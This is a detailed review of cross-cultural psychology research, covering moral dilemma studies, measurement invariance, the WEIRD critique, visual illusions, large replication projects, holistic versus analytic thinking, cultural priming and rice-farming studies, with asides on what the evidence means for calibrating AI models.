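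The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the Southern one. The Southern cluster had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Awad and colleagues also found that people in more individualist countries more strongly preferred to save the larger number. That result depends on country scores for individualism, which have the problems described earlier.

The visitors chose to take part, and those who gave personal details were mostly college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. Visitors needed internet access and presumably had some interest in technology or moral puzzles. The huge number of decisions makes random error tiny but does not correct for this selection. If the site attracted students in one country and a broader public in another, the difference between these groups would look like a cultural difference. The format also forced a choice,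 so visitors could not say that a person's status or sex should make no difference.

### The trolley problem in 45 countries

A better-controlled test came from the Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories that run the same study in many countries. Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated American trolley-problem experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices one person to save them.

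The experiments varied whether the agent used personal force, such as pushing the victim off a footbridge, or operated a switch that had the same result. They also varied whether the death was the means of stopping the trolley or a side effect of diverting it. In the original American study, personal force made the sacrifice less acceptable, especially when the death was the means.

Bago and colleagues sorted countries into the Moral Machine's three clusters. Personal force made the sacrifice less acceptable in all three. The combined effect of force and intention was clear in the Western cluster. In the Eastern and Southern clusters, the evidence for it was inconclusive and depended on which participants the researchers excluded.

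They had also expected the effects to vary with collectivism, but found no strong association between individualism or collectivism and people's judgements of the dilemmas. Culture may still influence these judgements, since collectivism is hard to measure. But the result gives little support for predicting moral judgements from a country's individualism score.

The result for personal force is relatively secure because it comes from comparing two stories within the same country. If people in one country are generally reluctant to call anything acceptable, they will rate both stories low, which affects the difference between the ratings much less than the ratings themselves. The same reluctance can distort a comparison of average ratings between countries.

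Adetula et al. (2026) used a similar design in Africa to test an American finding that the amount of wrongdoing matters more to people when an act causes harm than when it violates purity. An earlier report of the project covered 783 participants at twelve sites in five countries, and their judgements of severe harm were consistent with the American results.

### A utilitarianism scale without validated translations

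Participants in the trolley study also completed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Trolley problems capture only part of this, because someone may accept the sacrifice out of callousness instead of concern for the greater number. The scale therefore has two parts. Four items measure instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people to help more. The other five measure impartial beneficence, or equal concern for everyone. One of these is the statement that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it.

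The network translated the scale, other translators put each version back into English, and both teams discussed the discrepancies. But nobody had checked whether the new versions measured the same thing as the original. Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues (2024) did so afterwards, using the same data, in *Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages*.

Of the 14 language versions compared with the English one, only six (French, Italian, Russian, Slovak, Spanish and Turkish) reached configural invariance. The eight that failed included German and Chinese. Five of the six also had equal loadings, but none had equal intercepts. Reliability was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7.

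Differences in how the items worked often had little effect on scores, but in the Chinese version they shifted the total for impartial beneficence by about 5 points on a scale from 5 to 35. A researcher who ranked countries by these totals could mistake such a shift for a difference in moral outlook. Oshiro and colleagues did find that the French, Slovak and Spanish versions were similar enough for valid comparisons between them.

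Language is also a poor proxy for country. People in Spain, Mexico, Peru and several other countries answered in Spanish, and Oshiro and colleagues did not test whether the scale worked the same way in each country. These problems do not undermine the result on personal force, which does not depend on the scale.

### Shared judgements and country rankings

The findings that recur across countries are mostly about which of two options people prefer or condemn more. For example, people object more to killing someone by personal force than by flipping a switch, and most would rather save more lives than fewer.

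The MFQ-2 data show a similar pattern. In all 19 countries, average scores for care and proportionality were higher than for equality. A national habit of giving high or low ratings cannot explain this, since it would raise or lower all three scores. The wording may explain part of it, because several equality items are statements that everyone should have the same income, a more radical demand than comforting people who suffer.

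Political differences also follow a broadly similar pattern. Atari and colleagues analysed the 19 countries together and found that people on the left scored higher on care and equality, while people on the right scored higher on the other four foundations. The weaker links among Black Americans show that such a pattern need not hold equally in every group.

Rankings of countries are much less reliable. On care, eight of the 19 countries have averages between 3.77 and 3.96. With about 205 people per country, chance can easily produce a gap of 0.1 between two of them, even without any translation error.

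The largest gaps on purity are more reliable, despite the failed invariance test. Egypt's average of 4.19 is 1.68 points above Ireland's, or about two standard deviations (d = 2.1). The faulty intercepts would have to shift the average answer by more than a third of the whole scale to produce that gap by themselves. Purity scores are also closely related to religion, averaging 3.94 among Muslims, 3.21 among Christians and 2.45 among people with no religion. So it is reasonable to say that Egyptians attach more importance to purity, and especially to chastity, than the Irish do.

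Japan's scores are harder to interpret. Japan has the lowest average on five foundations, while Egypt has the highest on five. These include equality and proportionality, which often conflict. Japanese people may care less about all kinds of morality, or they may be more reluctant to say that a statement describes them extremely well. Agreement raises the score on every MFQ-2 item, so neither the questionnaire nor an invariance test can reliably distinguish the two explanations.

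One check is to subtract each country's average across all six foundations from its score on each one. Japan's purity score of 2.63 is only 0.10 below its average, and Egypt's is almost exactly at its average. After the subtraction, the gap between the two countries shrinks from 1.56 points to 0.11, while the gap between Egypt and Ireland is still about 0.8. Japan moves from 15th to 5th of the 19 countries on purity, just above Nigeria.

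But this correction would also erase any real difference in how much people care about morality in general. The published averages are not enough to determine which ranking is closer to the truth. A developer deciding how much weight an AI model should give to purity in Japan would choose a low weight based on one calculation and a high weight based on the other.

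## The WEIRD critique and the replication evidence

For most of psychology's history, researchers tested students at their own universities and drew conclusions about people in general, without running checks like the 45-country trolley study.

### Two claims in one acronym

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan made two separate claims in their 2010 critique. They argued that psychologists recruit participants from a narrow part of humanity, and that these participants are often outliers, near one end of the range when researchers compare many populations.

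Few psychologists dispute the WEIRD critique's claim about recruitment, which anyone can check by counting participants. Gervais (2021) complains in *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory* that many papers do not even report the nationality of their samples. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that more than 700 million adults have never been to school, while many participants in psychology experiments are university students.

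The claim about outliers is harder to check, because researchers have to test it trait by trait. Suppose psychologists want to know how many digits people can remember, and test only students in Ohio. If memory is the same everywhere, the result is right for everyone. If memory varies and Ohio is in the middle, the result is a fair estimate of the world average, but the study misses the variation. The result gives a false picture of the typical person only if Ohio is near one end of the range.

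Psychologists cannot tell from a narrow sample whether the people in it are typical or unusual, so narrow recruitment is a problem either way. But showing that samples are narrow does not show that WEIRD people are unusual. And if WEIRD people turn out to be typical in some respect, psychologists still know little about everyone else in other respects.

### The Müller-Lyer illusion

The most famous evidence that WEIRD people are outliers comes from the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line whose fins open outwards (>—<) looks longer than an equally long line with arrowheads at its ends (<—>).

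In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues reported a study in which nearly 2,000 people from 16 groups around the world saw twelve versions of the figure and said which line was longer. The difference in length varied across versions, and people scored higher the more often they chose the line that the illusion makes look longer. The illusion was strong for people in Evanston, Illinois, while San foragers in the Kalahari seemed hardly to see it.

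Segall and colleagues attributed the difference to carpentry. The far corner of a room looks like a line with fins that open outwards, and the near edge of a box looks like one with arrowheads. Someone who grows up among such corners may learn to treat the first line as farther away and therefore longer than it looks. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan adopted this explanation in 2010, calling the illusion "a kind of culturally evolved by-product", and stressed that the illusion was undetectable in two of the populations.

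Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this is almost certainly false. They collect five kinds of evidence that the illusion does not depend on a Western upbringing:

- Many animals are susceptible to it, including pigeons, horses and lizards. Guppies raised in a tank with only gravel and plants learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the lines were equal, they chose the one that looks longer to humans.
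- In laser-scanned landscapes without buildings, patterns resembling the line with outward fins tend to come from physically longer objects. Adding scenes with buildings does not strengthen the tendency.
- The illusion also works with semicircles or dots instead of straight fins.
- People feel it when they trace raised lines with a finger. One line has to be about 30% longer than the other to feel equal, compared with 28% by sight.
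- Nine children in India, blind from birth because of cataracts, all showed the illusion when doctors removed the eyepatch after surgery.

Henrich and colleagues objected in 2022 that the study of the children was tiny, that its measure was crude and that the children might have had some sight earlier in life. Amir and Firestone reply that the chance of all nine children choosing the expected line by guessing was 1 in 512. They also cite people who cannot perceive light but experience the illusion by touch.

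This is strong evidence against the idea that culture creates the illusion. It is weaker evidence about whether culture changes the illusion's strength, because the children's choices show that they saw it, but not whether they saw it as strongly as people in Evanston do.

The old data on how the illusion's strength differs between groups are contradictory. The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported in 1905 that the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in thatched huts in the jungles of India, were more susceptible than the English. A 1970 study in South Africa found a stronger illusion among rural Xhosa than among urban Xhosa. In Segall's own survey, only two of the non-Western groups lived mainly in round houses, and one of these, the Zulu, was slightly more susceptible than average.

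Segall's team also excluded people with suspicious patterns of answers, including anyone who chose the line favoured by the illusion every time. In some groups this removed more than half the participants. With everyone included, the Zulu results were closer to those of the Western groups. One administrator admitted wanting to correct people who gave unexpected answers.

One of Amir and Firestone's weaker objections to the carpentry theory is that South African mineworkers showed low susceptibility to the illusion, even though a mine is full of straight lines. The theory is about what people see as they grow up, and the miners may have grown up somewhere quite different. And if the old data are too poor to show that the illusion varies between cultures, they can't rule out that it does.

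The closest thing to a reply is *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, which reports new data on several other illusions. The participants were city dwellers in Britain and the United States, residents of a developing town in Namibia, and Namibian villagers. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* describes one result, for the Coffer illusion, a pattern in which people can see either rectangles or circles. 97% of the British and American participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of the Himba participants from traditional villages saw only circles or saw them first.

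The gap is too large to be due to chance. But the Coffer pattern contains both shapes, so neither group is making a mistake, whereas the Müller-Lyer figure makes people misjudge a length. Experience may determine which shape people notice first even if the length illusion is innate. *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception*, which covers the same research, acknowledges that some earlier comparisons of rural and urban perception found limited effects or had limited methods. The new results therefore support the idea that experience affects what people see, but they are not evidence that it affects the Müller-Lyer illusion, the most famous example of that idea.

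### Findings that also fail at home

When an American finding does not appear in another country, culture may be the reason, or the original finding may have been wrong, which happens often. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarizes a project in which researchers tried to replicate results from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. 49% succeeded by the most common criterion, which is a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. The observed effects shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10, so the variation explained fell from about 6% to 1%.

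Tyner and 291 co-authors published these results in *Nature* in April 2026. The papers they tested date from 2009 to 2018, and later work may hold up better because many journals have since tightened their rules. No field's findings were consistently more repeatable than those of the others, so the problem extends beyond psychology.

If about half of published findings fail to replicate, a failure in Kenya is weak evidence that Kenyans are different. Researchers need to know whether the experiment still works in Ohio, and the best way to find out is to run it in many places at once with the same protocol.

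### Many Labs 2

*Many labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tried to replicate 28 published findings with 15,305 participants at 125 sites in 36 countries and territories. Other researchers reviewed the protocols in advance. About half the sites ran each study, and each participant completed 13 or 15 studies in one sitting.

Fifteen of the 28 findings replicated at the usual significance threshold (p < 0.05), and 14 of them also met a very strict threshold (p < 0.0001). The median effect size (d) fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications, and nine effects pointed in the opposite direction from the original. The replications had so many participants that small samples cannot explain most of the failures.

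The findings that failed to replicate in Klein and colleagues' study tended to fail nearly everywhere. Psychologists sometimes defend a failed finding by saying that it depends on local conditions, in which case it should appear at some sites and not at others. Klein and colleagues tested whether results varied between sites by more than chance. Results varied this much for 11 of the 28 findings, but most of these were among the largest effects. Only one effect that was near zero overall varied significantly.

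They also compared WEIRD countries with less WEIRD ones. They gave each country a score for each of the five letters, averaged the scores and split the countries into two groups at the mean. The size of the effect differed significantly between the groups for only three of the 28 findings. These were about what people associate with living in the north or south of a city, when people call a side effect intentional, and formal and intuitive reasoning.

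Klein and colleagues labelled this comparison exploratory but featured it in their abstract. Gervais reports that the senior author, Brian Nosek, called the result "particularly stunning". By September 2023, 50 of the 403 articles that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues examined had cited the project in connection with culture or WEIRD samples.

### Who took part, and how the countries were divided

The 2024 reanalysis by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues comes from critics with an interest in the outcome, including Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan. The original study of formal and intuitive reasoning was Norenzayan's. However, most of the critics' objections concern facts about the data that others can check.

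Although the project covered 36 countries, 39% of the participants were in the United States. The sites were universities and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. A student in India or Turkey probably has more in common with American students than most people in those countries do, so samples like these are likely to understate the differences between countries.

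The division into two groups was crude as well. It put Chile with Germany and Sweden but separated it from Uruguay, and it put South Africa with China and India. A university in Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates, counted as "non-rich", although Gervais notes that its building has gold-leaf pillars. He also notes that its students came from 94 countries. The analysis assigned everyone the culture of the country where they took the test, even though up to 61% of participants at sites in the Emirates had been born abroad.

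Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan also did not mean the WEIRD acronym as a scale. They wrote in 2010 that their contrasts between populations did not form a single continuum. Two equally rich and democratic countries can still differ in family structure or religion, which may matter more for a given finding.

The choice of findings also raises a problem. The study about north and south originally compared Americans with people in Hong Kong. Its logic depends on where a city's richer districts lie, and they need not be in the north. If people in a third country did not associate the north with wealth, the effect would not replicate there, but the theory behind the study could still be correct.

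### Measuring cultural distance

To replace the two groups, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used a measure of cultural distance that Michael Muthukrishna, one of their number, had published with others in 2020. It adapts a statistic that geneticists use to compare populations. Each survey question plays the part of a gene, and the possible answers play the part of its variants. For each question, the basic idea is

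cultural distance = variation between the groups / total variation

Suppose 80% of people in country A and 40% in country B say that most people can be trusted. The variation in a yes-or-no answer is the share who say yes times the share who say no, which is 0.16 in A and 0.24 in B, or 0.20 on average. If the two countries count equally, 60% of the combined group say yes, so the total variation is 0.24. The remaining 0.04 is variation between the countries, and the distance is its share of the total, 0.04 / 0.24, or about 0.17. If 60% and 50% said yes instead, the distance would be only 0.01.

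Muthukrishna and colleagues combined many questions from the World Values Survey in this way. A distance of 0 means two countries have the same distribution of answers. Germany is 0.069 from the United States, and the most distant countries are about 0.3 away. A single yes-or-no question would give a distance of 0.069 if about 63% of people said yes in one country and 37% in the other.

The measure has advantages over the country scores described earlier, because it uses the whole distribution of answers and does not assume that the questions add up to a construct such as individualism. But differences caused by a mistranslated question or a national habit of agreeing with statements still count as distance. The measure also has no direction, so two countries equally far from the United States may be very different from each other. And it summarizes answers about values and beliefs, which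 may have little to do with how people see a line or judge a side effect.

By this measure, the average participant in Many Labs 2 was only 0.062 from the United States, less than the distance to Germany. The many Americans lower that average because they count as zero, and among everyone else it must have been about 0.1. Still, 91% of the samples came from countries less than 0.15 away, about half the distance to the farthest countries.

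### What the test could have detected

A study can have ample power to detect an effect and still have little power to detect differences in that effect between countries. Power is the chance that a test will find something that is really there. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues estimated it by simulating studies at 60 sites, drawn from countries in roughly the same proportions as in Many Labs 2. They set the true effect in each country as

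effect in country = effect in US × (1 − influence × distance / largest distance)

With an influence of 0, culture makes no difference to the effect. With 0.5, the effect is half as large in the most distant country as in the United States, and with 1 it disappears there. The simulations, 1,000 at each level, started from an American effect of d = 0.35, which is typical of social psychology. The table shows how often two of the project's tests detected a difference in the simulations, then the share of findings for which they detected one in the real data.

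| Influence of culture | Variation between sites (Q test) | WEIRD against less WEIRD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% |
| Moderate (0.5) | 1% | 4% |
| Strong (1) | 6% | 28% |
| Real data from Many Labs 2 | 39% | 11% |

So even if an effect vanished in the most distant countries, the comparison of WEIRD with less WEIRD countries would fail to detect the difference about 72% of the time. Differences in smaller effects are even harder to detect, and 16 of the 28 replications had an effect size (d) below 0.20.

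If all 28 findings had been typical effects, the test would have flagged about one of them under moderate cultural influence and about eight under strong influence. It flagged three, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues take as a sign that culture has at least a moderate influence. But the count could also be three if three findings depended heavily on culture and the other 25 did not depend on it at all. The test has too little power to show whether culture matters a little or a lot.

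The Q test is also inconclusive. It detected variation between sites for 39% of the real findings, far more than the 6% in the simulation with strong influence. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues could reproduce such a high rate only by assuming that effects reverse in the most distant countries. However, only culture made sites differ in their simulations. Real sites also differ in how carefully staff run the study and how tired the participants are, so some of the variation may not be cultural.

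They then reanalysed the real data, following a preregistered plan. When they used cultural distance instead of the two groups, four findings varied significantly rather than three, and only two of those four had varied significantly in the original analysis. When they classified people by country of birth, no findings varied significantly. That analysis required at least 36 people per country, so it excluded 1,735 participants from 153 countries, which removed much of the cultural diversity. They concluded that better measures did not substantially alter the project's result.

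In one exploratory check, participants in the United States who were born abroad responded differently from those born there in 12 of 23 studies. This suggests that a sample's location is a poor guide to its members' culture. But the analysis only added migration status as a control variable, so it shows that immigrants gave different answers. It doesn't show whether the psychological effects were stronger or weaker for them.

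More participants of the same kind would not solve the problem. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recommend recruiting fewer Americans, choosing sites where a theory predicts a difference, and calculating in advance how large a difference the study could detect. They also suggest giving each person fewer tasks, because participants may be inattentive by their thirteenth experiment.

### An intuition about knowledge in 19 regions

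A large multi-country study can give a clearer answer when the question is whether an effect exists at all. *Registered Replication Report* (Hall, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) tested an intuition about knowledge on 4,724 people in 19 regions. Suppose someone looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Their belief about the time is true and they have a good reason for it, but they are right only by luck. The philosopher Edmund Gettier used cases like this to argue that a justified true belief is not always knowledge.

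An earlier experiment by Turri and colleagues tested one such case and found no sign that ordinary people share this intuition. Hall and colleagues used three stories and gave each participant both ordinary and Gettier-type cases. Participants were 1.86 times more likely in the ordinary cases than in the Gettier-type cases to say that the person in the story had knowledge, so the intuition is not confined to philosophers.

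That figure combines all the regions, so it does not show that the intuition is equally strong in each region, or even present in all of them. The effect also varied by story, and was smallest in the one that Turri and colleagues had used, where it was about as small as in their original experiment. Researchers who tested one country with that story and another country with a different one could easily mistake the difference between the stories for a difference between cultures.

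## Cultural differences in laboratory tasks

Laboratory tasks, such as drawing a line, avoid several faults of questionnaires, because participants do not have to compare themselves with their neighbours or decide how strongly they agree with a statement. One of the best-known theories in cross-cultural psychology depends on such tasks.

### The theory and the framed-line test

In 2001, Richard Nisbett and colleagues proposed that East Asians tend to think holistically and Westerners analytically. Holistic thinkers attend to an object's context and its relationships with other things, while analytic thinkers focus on the object itself, sort things into categories and apply formal rules. *Cross-cultural similarities and differences in perception of tasks of varying complexity* (Čeněk, 2025) describes an early experiment in which Americans who looked at an underwater scene tended to report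 seeing fish, while Japanese participants tended to report underwater life. Psychologists have traced the difference to Greek and Confucian philosophy, to farming, and to whether people see themselves as independent or as bound to others.

Kitayama, Duffy and colleagues (2003), in *Perceiving an Object and Its Context in Different Cultures*, introduced the framed-line test, which measures how well people ignore context and how well they use it:

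1. The participant looks at a square frame with a vertical line hanging from the middle of its top edge.
2. The participant moves to a table in the opposite corner of the room, where there is an empty frame that may be larger, smaller or the same size.
3. In the absolute task, the participant draws a line as long as the first one. In the relative task, the new line must take up the same proportion of its frame as the first line did.
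4. The researchers measure how many millimetres the drawn line is from the correct length.

For example, one line was 62 mm long in a frame 89 mm high, and the second frame was 179 mm high. The correct answer is 62 mm in the absolute task and about 125 mm in the relative task (62 / 89 × 179). The theory predicts that Americans will do better at the first task and Japanese people at the second. That is what happened with 20 students in Kyoto and 20 students of European descent in Chicago:

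| Average error | Absolute task | Relative task |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese students | 6.05 mm | 4.52 mm |
| American students | 3.71 mm | 6.35 mm |

The details fit the theory less well. If Japanese students could not ignore the frame, their lines in the absolute task should have been too long in larger frames and too short in smaller ones. But overly long and overly short lines were about equally common for every combination of frames. Even when the two frames were the same size, so that copying the proportion would also have given the right length, the Japanese students' average error was 7.1 mm when they had to match the length and 4.0 mm when they had to match the proportion. They were less precise in the absolute task, but there is little sign that the frame misled them.

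A second study with 111 students included Americans in Japan and Japanese people in Chicago. Both groups of visitors performed much like their hosts, although the Americans had been in Japan for four months at most. Kitayama and colleagues concluded that these habits are malleable. But a Japanese experimenter tested everyone in Japan and an American tested everyone in Chicago, so a difference in how the two laboratories ran the task could have produced the same result.

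### Replications in the United States

In a preregistered study, *Do Easterners and Westerners Differ in Visual Cognition?*, Hakim, Simons and colleagues (2017) repeated three well-known tasks with a much larger sample than the original studies. The tasks tested whether people favour the whole or its parts, how well they judge absolute and relative length, and how well they notice changes in a picture. American students and Asian international students in the United States showed few consistent differences. Chinese students differed from Americans in detecting changes, but only on some measures.

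Another replication used the rod-and-frame task, in which people try to turn a rod upright while a tilted frame surrounding it biases their judgement. A study in 2000 had found Americans more accurate than Chinese people. *Re-assessing the role of culture on the visual orientation perception* (Willey and Liu, 2022) found no difference between participants of East Asian and European descent. The frame influenced women more than men, as in many earlier studies, so the task was sensitive enough to detect a known effect.

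According to Neuroscience News' *Some Claim Culture Affects Our Basic Visual Perception*, 342 students at the University of California, Los Angeles took part in one experiment, and 216 of them also did a second. Recent immigrants did not differ significantly from people whose families had been in the country longer. But only 44 of the East Asian students who completed both experiments were first-generation immigrants or non-citizens, compared with 57 white students. With groups of that size, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.56, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

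Both replications took place in the United States, so they don't rule out a difference between people in Kyoto and people in Chicago. Defenders of the theory can cite the framed-line study, in which visitors performed much like their hosts. But if a few months abroad can remove the difference, then the difference is a poor basis for predicting how someone from Japan will think.

### Eleven countries

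*Investigating the geography of thought across 11 countries* (Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues, 2024) tested 993 university students in Armenia, Australia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Ghana, the Philippines, Slovakia, Taiwan and Turkey. This study was also preregistered. Two of the three tasks used large figures made up of smaller ones, and the third used simple shapes hidden in complex ones. Statistical models of the reaction times helped separate how efficiently people processed the figures from how cautiously they answered.

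The countries differed, but those that psychologists usually describe as holistic or analytic did not consistently show the pattern the theory predicts. The University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026) reports that the Filipino students' results closely resembled those of the Slovak students. Čeněk, who worked on the study, adds that the ranking of countries changed from task to task.

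The researchers also tried to predict the results from Hofstede's and Schwartz's country scores. Individualism and long-term orientation were associated with both analytic and holistic thinking, although the theory links individualism only to analytic thinking. Many of the other scores had no significant effect.

The study had no participants from the United States, Japan or mainland China, so it did not directly test the comparison the theory was built on. Some students took part in a laboratory and others online, which adds noise. But if East and West generally differed in holistic and analytic thinking, some trace of that difference should have appeared across these 11 countries.

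### Where people look

The strongest evidence for the theory comes from eye-tracking, which records where people look when a task has no right answer. In *Exploring cross-cultural variations in visual attention patterns inside and outside national borders* (Šašinková, Čeněk and colleagues, 2023), 242 students wore virtual-reality headsets and viewed 28 scenes for four seconds each. Every scene had two prominent objects, such as a scooter and a car, in front of a detailed background.

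| Sample | Students | Average time spent looking at the two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 51 | 0.69 seconds |
| Ghana | 39 | 1.22 seconds |
| Eastern Turkey | 56 | 1.33 seconds |
| Czechia | 42 | 1.55 seconds |
| Western Turkey | 54 | 1.76 seconds |

The Taiwanese students differed clearly from the other samples. Even the smallest gap, between Taiwan and Ghana, had a standardized effect size of about 1.3, far too large to be due to sampling chance. Women looked at the objects less than men did, but the Taiwanese and Czech samples had similar shares of women (69% and 67%), and the pattern remained when the researchers controlled for gender.

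The other four samples fit the theory less well. The researchers had expected the Czech students to focus most on the objects, but the students from western Turkey had the highest average. The two Turkish samples differed by about 0.9 standard deviations, a gap that a single score for Turkey would not show.

Čeněk reports a similar study with flat pictures and 408 people from seven samples, in which the Taiwanese again spent the least time looking at the main objects. This supports the earlier result, but the same research group ran both studies. The students in the virtual-reality study also viewed flat scenes as part of a larger set of tests, so the two samples may overlap. Taiwan was the only East Asian country in either study, so neither shows whether people in Japan or Korea look at scenes in the same way.

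### One thinking style or several

The difference in attention between Czech and Taiwanese students depends on how researchers measure it. Čeněk, Tsai and Šašinka (2020), in *Cultural variations in global and local attention and eye-movement patterns*, gave students from both countries an eye-tracking task and a test with large figures made up of small ones. The Taiwanese students spent more time looking at backgrounds in the eye-tracking task, but the two groups' reaction times on the figures did not clearly differ.

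*Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests* (Lacko, Prošek and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered study of 392 Czech adults. The study began with six measures of the two styles and dropped two, a questionnaire and a computer version of the framed-line test. Among the remaining four, the average correlation between measures of the same style was only 0.09, slightly lower than the 0.11 between measures of opposite styles.

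Unreliable measures correlate less strongly than the things they measure. Retest reliabilities in this study were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, so correcting for this would raise the correlation of 0.09 only to about 0.15. The framed-line test had reliabilities of 0.44 and 0.53. People who were better at its relative task were also better at mentally rotating objects (r = 0.36), so the test may partly measure spatial ability. The paper version could work better, but the study did not test it.

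Even if individuals' scores on different tasks are unrelated, the tasks could all show the same difference between countries. The 11-country study makes this less likely, at least for simple perceptual tasks, because the countries ranked differently from task to task. Čeněk concludes that "analytic" and "holistic" each cover several partly separate processes. If so, we can't infer much about how Taiwanese students classify objects or explain other people's behaviour from the fact that they look more at backgrounds.

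### Six attempts to switch a culture on

Comparing two countries cannot show that culture causes a difference, because countries also differ in their schools, wealth and politics. Cultural priming seemed to solve this problem. Researchers took people who had grown up with two cultures, reminded them of one, and tested whether they began to think in its style. The researchers assigned the reminders at random, which was almost like assigning people a culture at random.

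In 1997, Ying-yi Hong and colleagues showed students in Hong Kong either Chinese images, such as the Great Wall, or American ones, such as Mickey Mouse. The students then saw a picture of one fish swimming ahead of a group and had to explain why. Saying that the fish was leading the others counted as an internal explanation, because it refers to the fish itself, while saying that the others were chasing it counted as external. In one experiment, 84% of students who had seen American images gave internal explanations, compared with 52% of those who had seen Chinese images.

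In *Are Hong Kongese still bicultural?*, Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales (2025) report six preregistered attempts to reproduce this effect. They measured how confident people were in an internal explanation and what explanations people wrote in their own words. In the table, a positive d means that American or Western images led to more internal explanations than Chinese images did, as in 1997.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect on confidence (d) | Effect on written explanations (d) |
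|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1997 | Students | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 369 students | 0.07 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 434 students | −0.29 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 330 adults aged 30 or over | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 565 adults aged 18–39 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 451 people aged 18–25 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| 6 | 522 adults aged 18–65 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| All six combined | 2,671 people | −0.04 | −0.04 |

The researchers varied the images, the age of the participants and the language of the materials. From the fourth experiment on, they also used a picture in which the leading fish stood out more, because earlier work suggested that priming depends on this. None of these changes restored the effect. The researchers estimated that each experiment had a 70% to 90% chance of detecting an effect on confidence as large as the original one. If the effect had still been that large, the chance of all six missing it would have been about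 3 in 100,000.

Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales think Hong Kong has probably changed. They consider it unlikely that the original result was a false positive, because other researchers had found priming effects there. The share of Hong Kong residents aged 18 to 29 who identified as Chinese in a broad sense fell from 31.6% in 1997 to 8.1% in 2021. Some of the images may also have lost their meaning, since young people may not know Mr Bean, for example.

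This explanation is possible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. The third experiment counts somewhat against it, because many of its participants had grown up under British rule and still showed no effect. Earlier positive results are also weak evidence if studies that found no effect were less likely to be published.

Under either explanation, researchers cannot assume that a cue will put people in a cultural mindset. If the original result was a false positive, the cue may never have worked. If Hong Kong has changed, the effect depends on the population and the time, so researchers have to check that the cue still works before using it to study anything else. The experiments tested one kind of judgement in one city, so priming might still work for other outcomes or for immigrants. They also did not test the effect of giving a language model a nationality in a prompt,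 which needs its own tests.

### Economic games in small-scale societies

Economic games provide better evidence that behaviour differs between societies. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the other player accepts, they divide it that way, and if not, neither gets anything. Around 2000, Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists ran this game in 15 small-scale societies, including groups of foragers, herders and small farmers.

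Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Students in industrial countries usually offer between 40% and 50%. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people bought and sold more in markets, and where making a living depended more on cooperation outside the family. A second round of studies, published in 2010, used more uniform procedures and again found higher offers where people relied more on markets.

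These studies compared people whose lives differed far more than those of students in two cities, and the players' choices affected what they earned. The link with markets is a correlation across a small number of societies, so it does not show that trade makes people fairer. Games can also have different meanings in different places. In a related game, players contribute to a common pot. Orma herders in Kenya likened it to harambee, the local custom of collecting money for projects such as schools, so their contributions may have reflected that custom more than a general willingness to cooperate.

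### Rice farmers and wheat farmers

The rice theory attributes some cultural differences to farming. Paddy rice traditionally needed shared irrigation and about twice as much labour as wheat, so rice farmers depended more on their neighbours. In *Large-scale psychological differences within China explained by rice vs. wheat agriculture* (2014), Thomas Talhelm and colleagues reported that students from rice-growing southern China thought more holistically than students from the wheat-growing north. Hu and Yuan (2015) objected to how the study grouped other crops, such as corn and soybeans. A more serious problem is that northern and southern China also differ in climate, history and family institutions.

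*People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic* (Talhelm and Dong, 2024) avoids much of this problem by comparing two state farms in Ningxia, a region in northern China. The government set them up 56 km apart in the 1950s, one growing rice and the other wheat. Their temperature and rainfall are nearly the same, but most of the wheat farm lies too far above the Yellow River for affordable irrigation. The government assigned people to the farms with little regard for their background. Of the 234 farmers in the study, only one was born in a province that mainly grows rice.

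The farmers did three tasks:

- They drew circles for themselves and for members of their family. Rice farmers drew themselves less large in comparison with the others.
- They imagined rewarding or punishing a friend and a stranger who had behaved identically in a business deal. Rice farmers favoured the friend more.
- They chose which of two things went best with a third. Rice farmers more often paired things by their relationship, such as a rabbit with a carrot, instead of by category, such as a rabbit with a cat.

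The effects were small, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.18, so the type of farm accounted for about 2% to 3% of the variation between farmers. The difference in thinking style was 28% as large as the one between northern and southern China in the earlier study.

The difference in thinking style between the two farms also depended on adjusting for age, mother's education and other characteristics. Without these adjustments, it was not significant (p = 0.52). Adjusting for age is reasonable, since older farmers were much more likely to choose relational pairs. But Talhelm and Dong did not preregister the study, so they had not committed to these adjustments in advance. They also could not sample the farmers at random. The circle task had no significant result when farmers drew friends. The researchers had added the family version after the first few farmers struggled to think of friends to draw.

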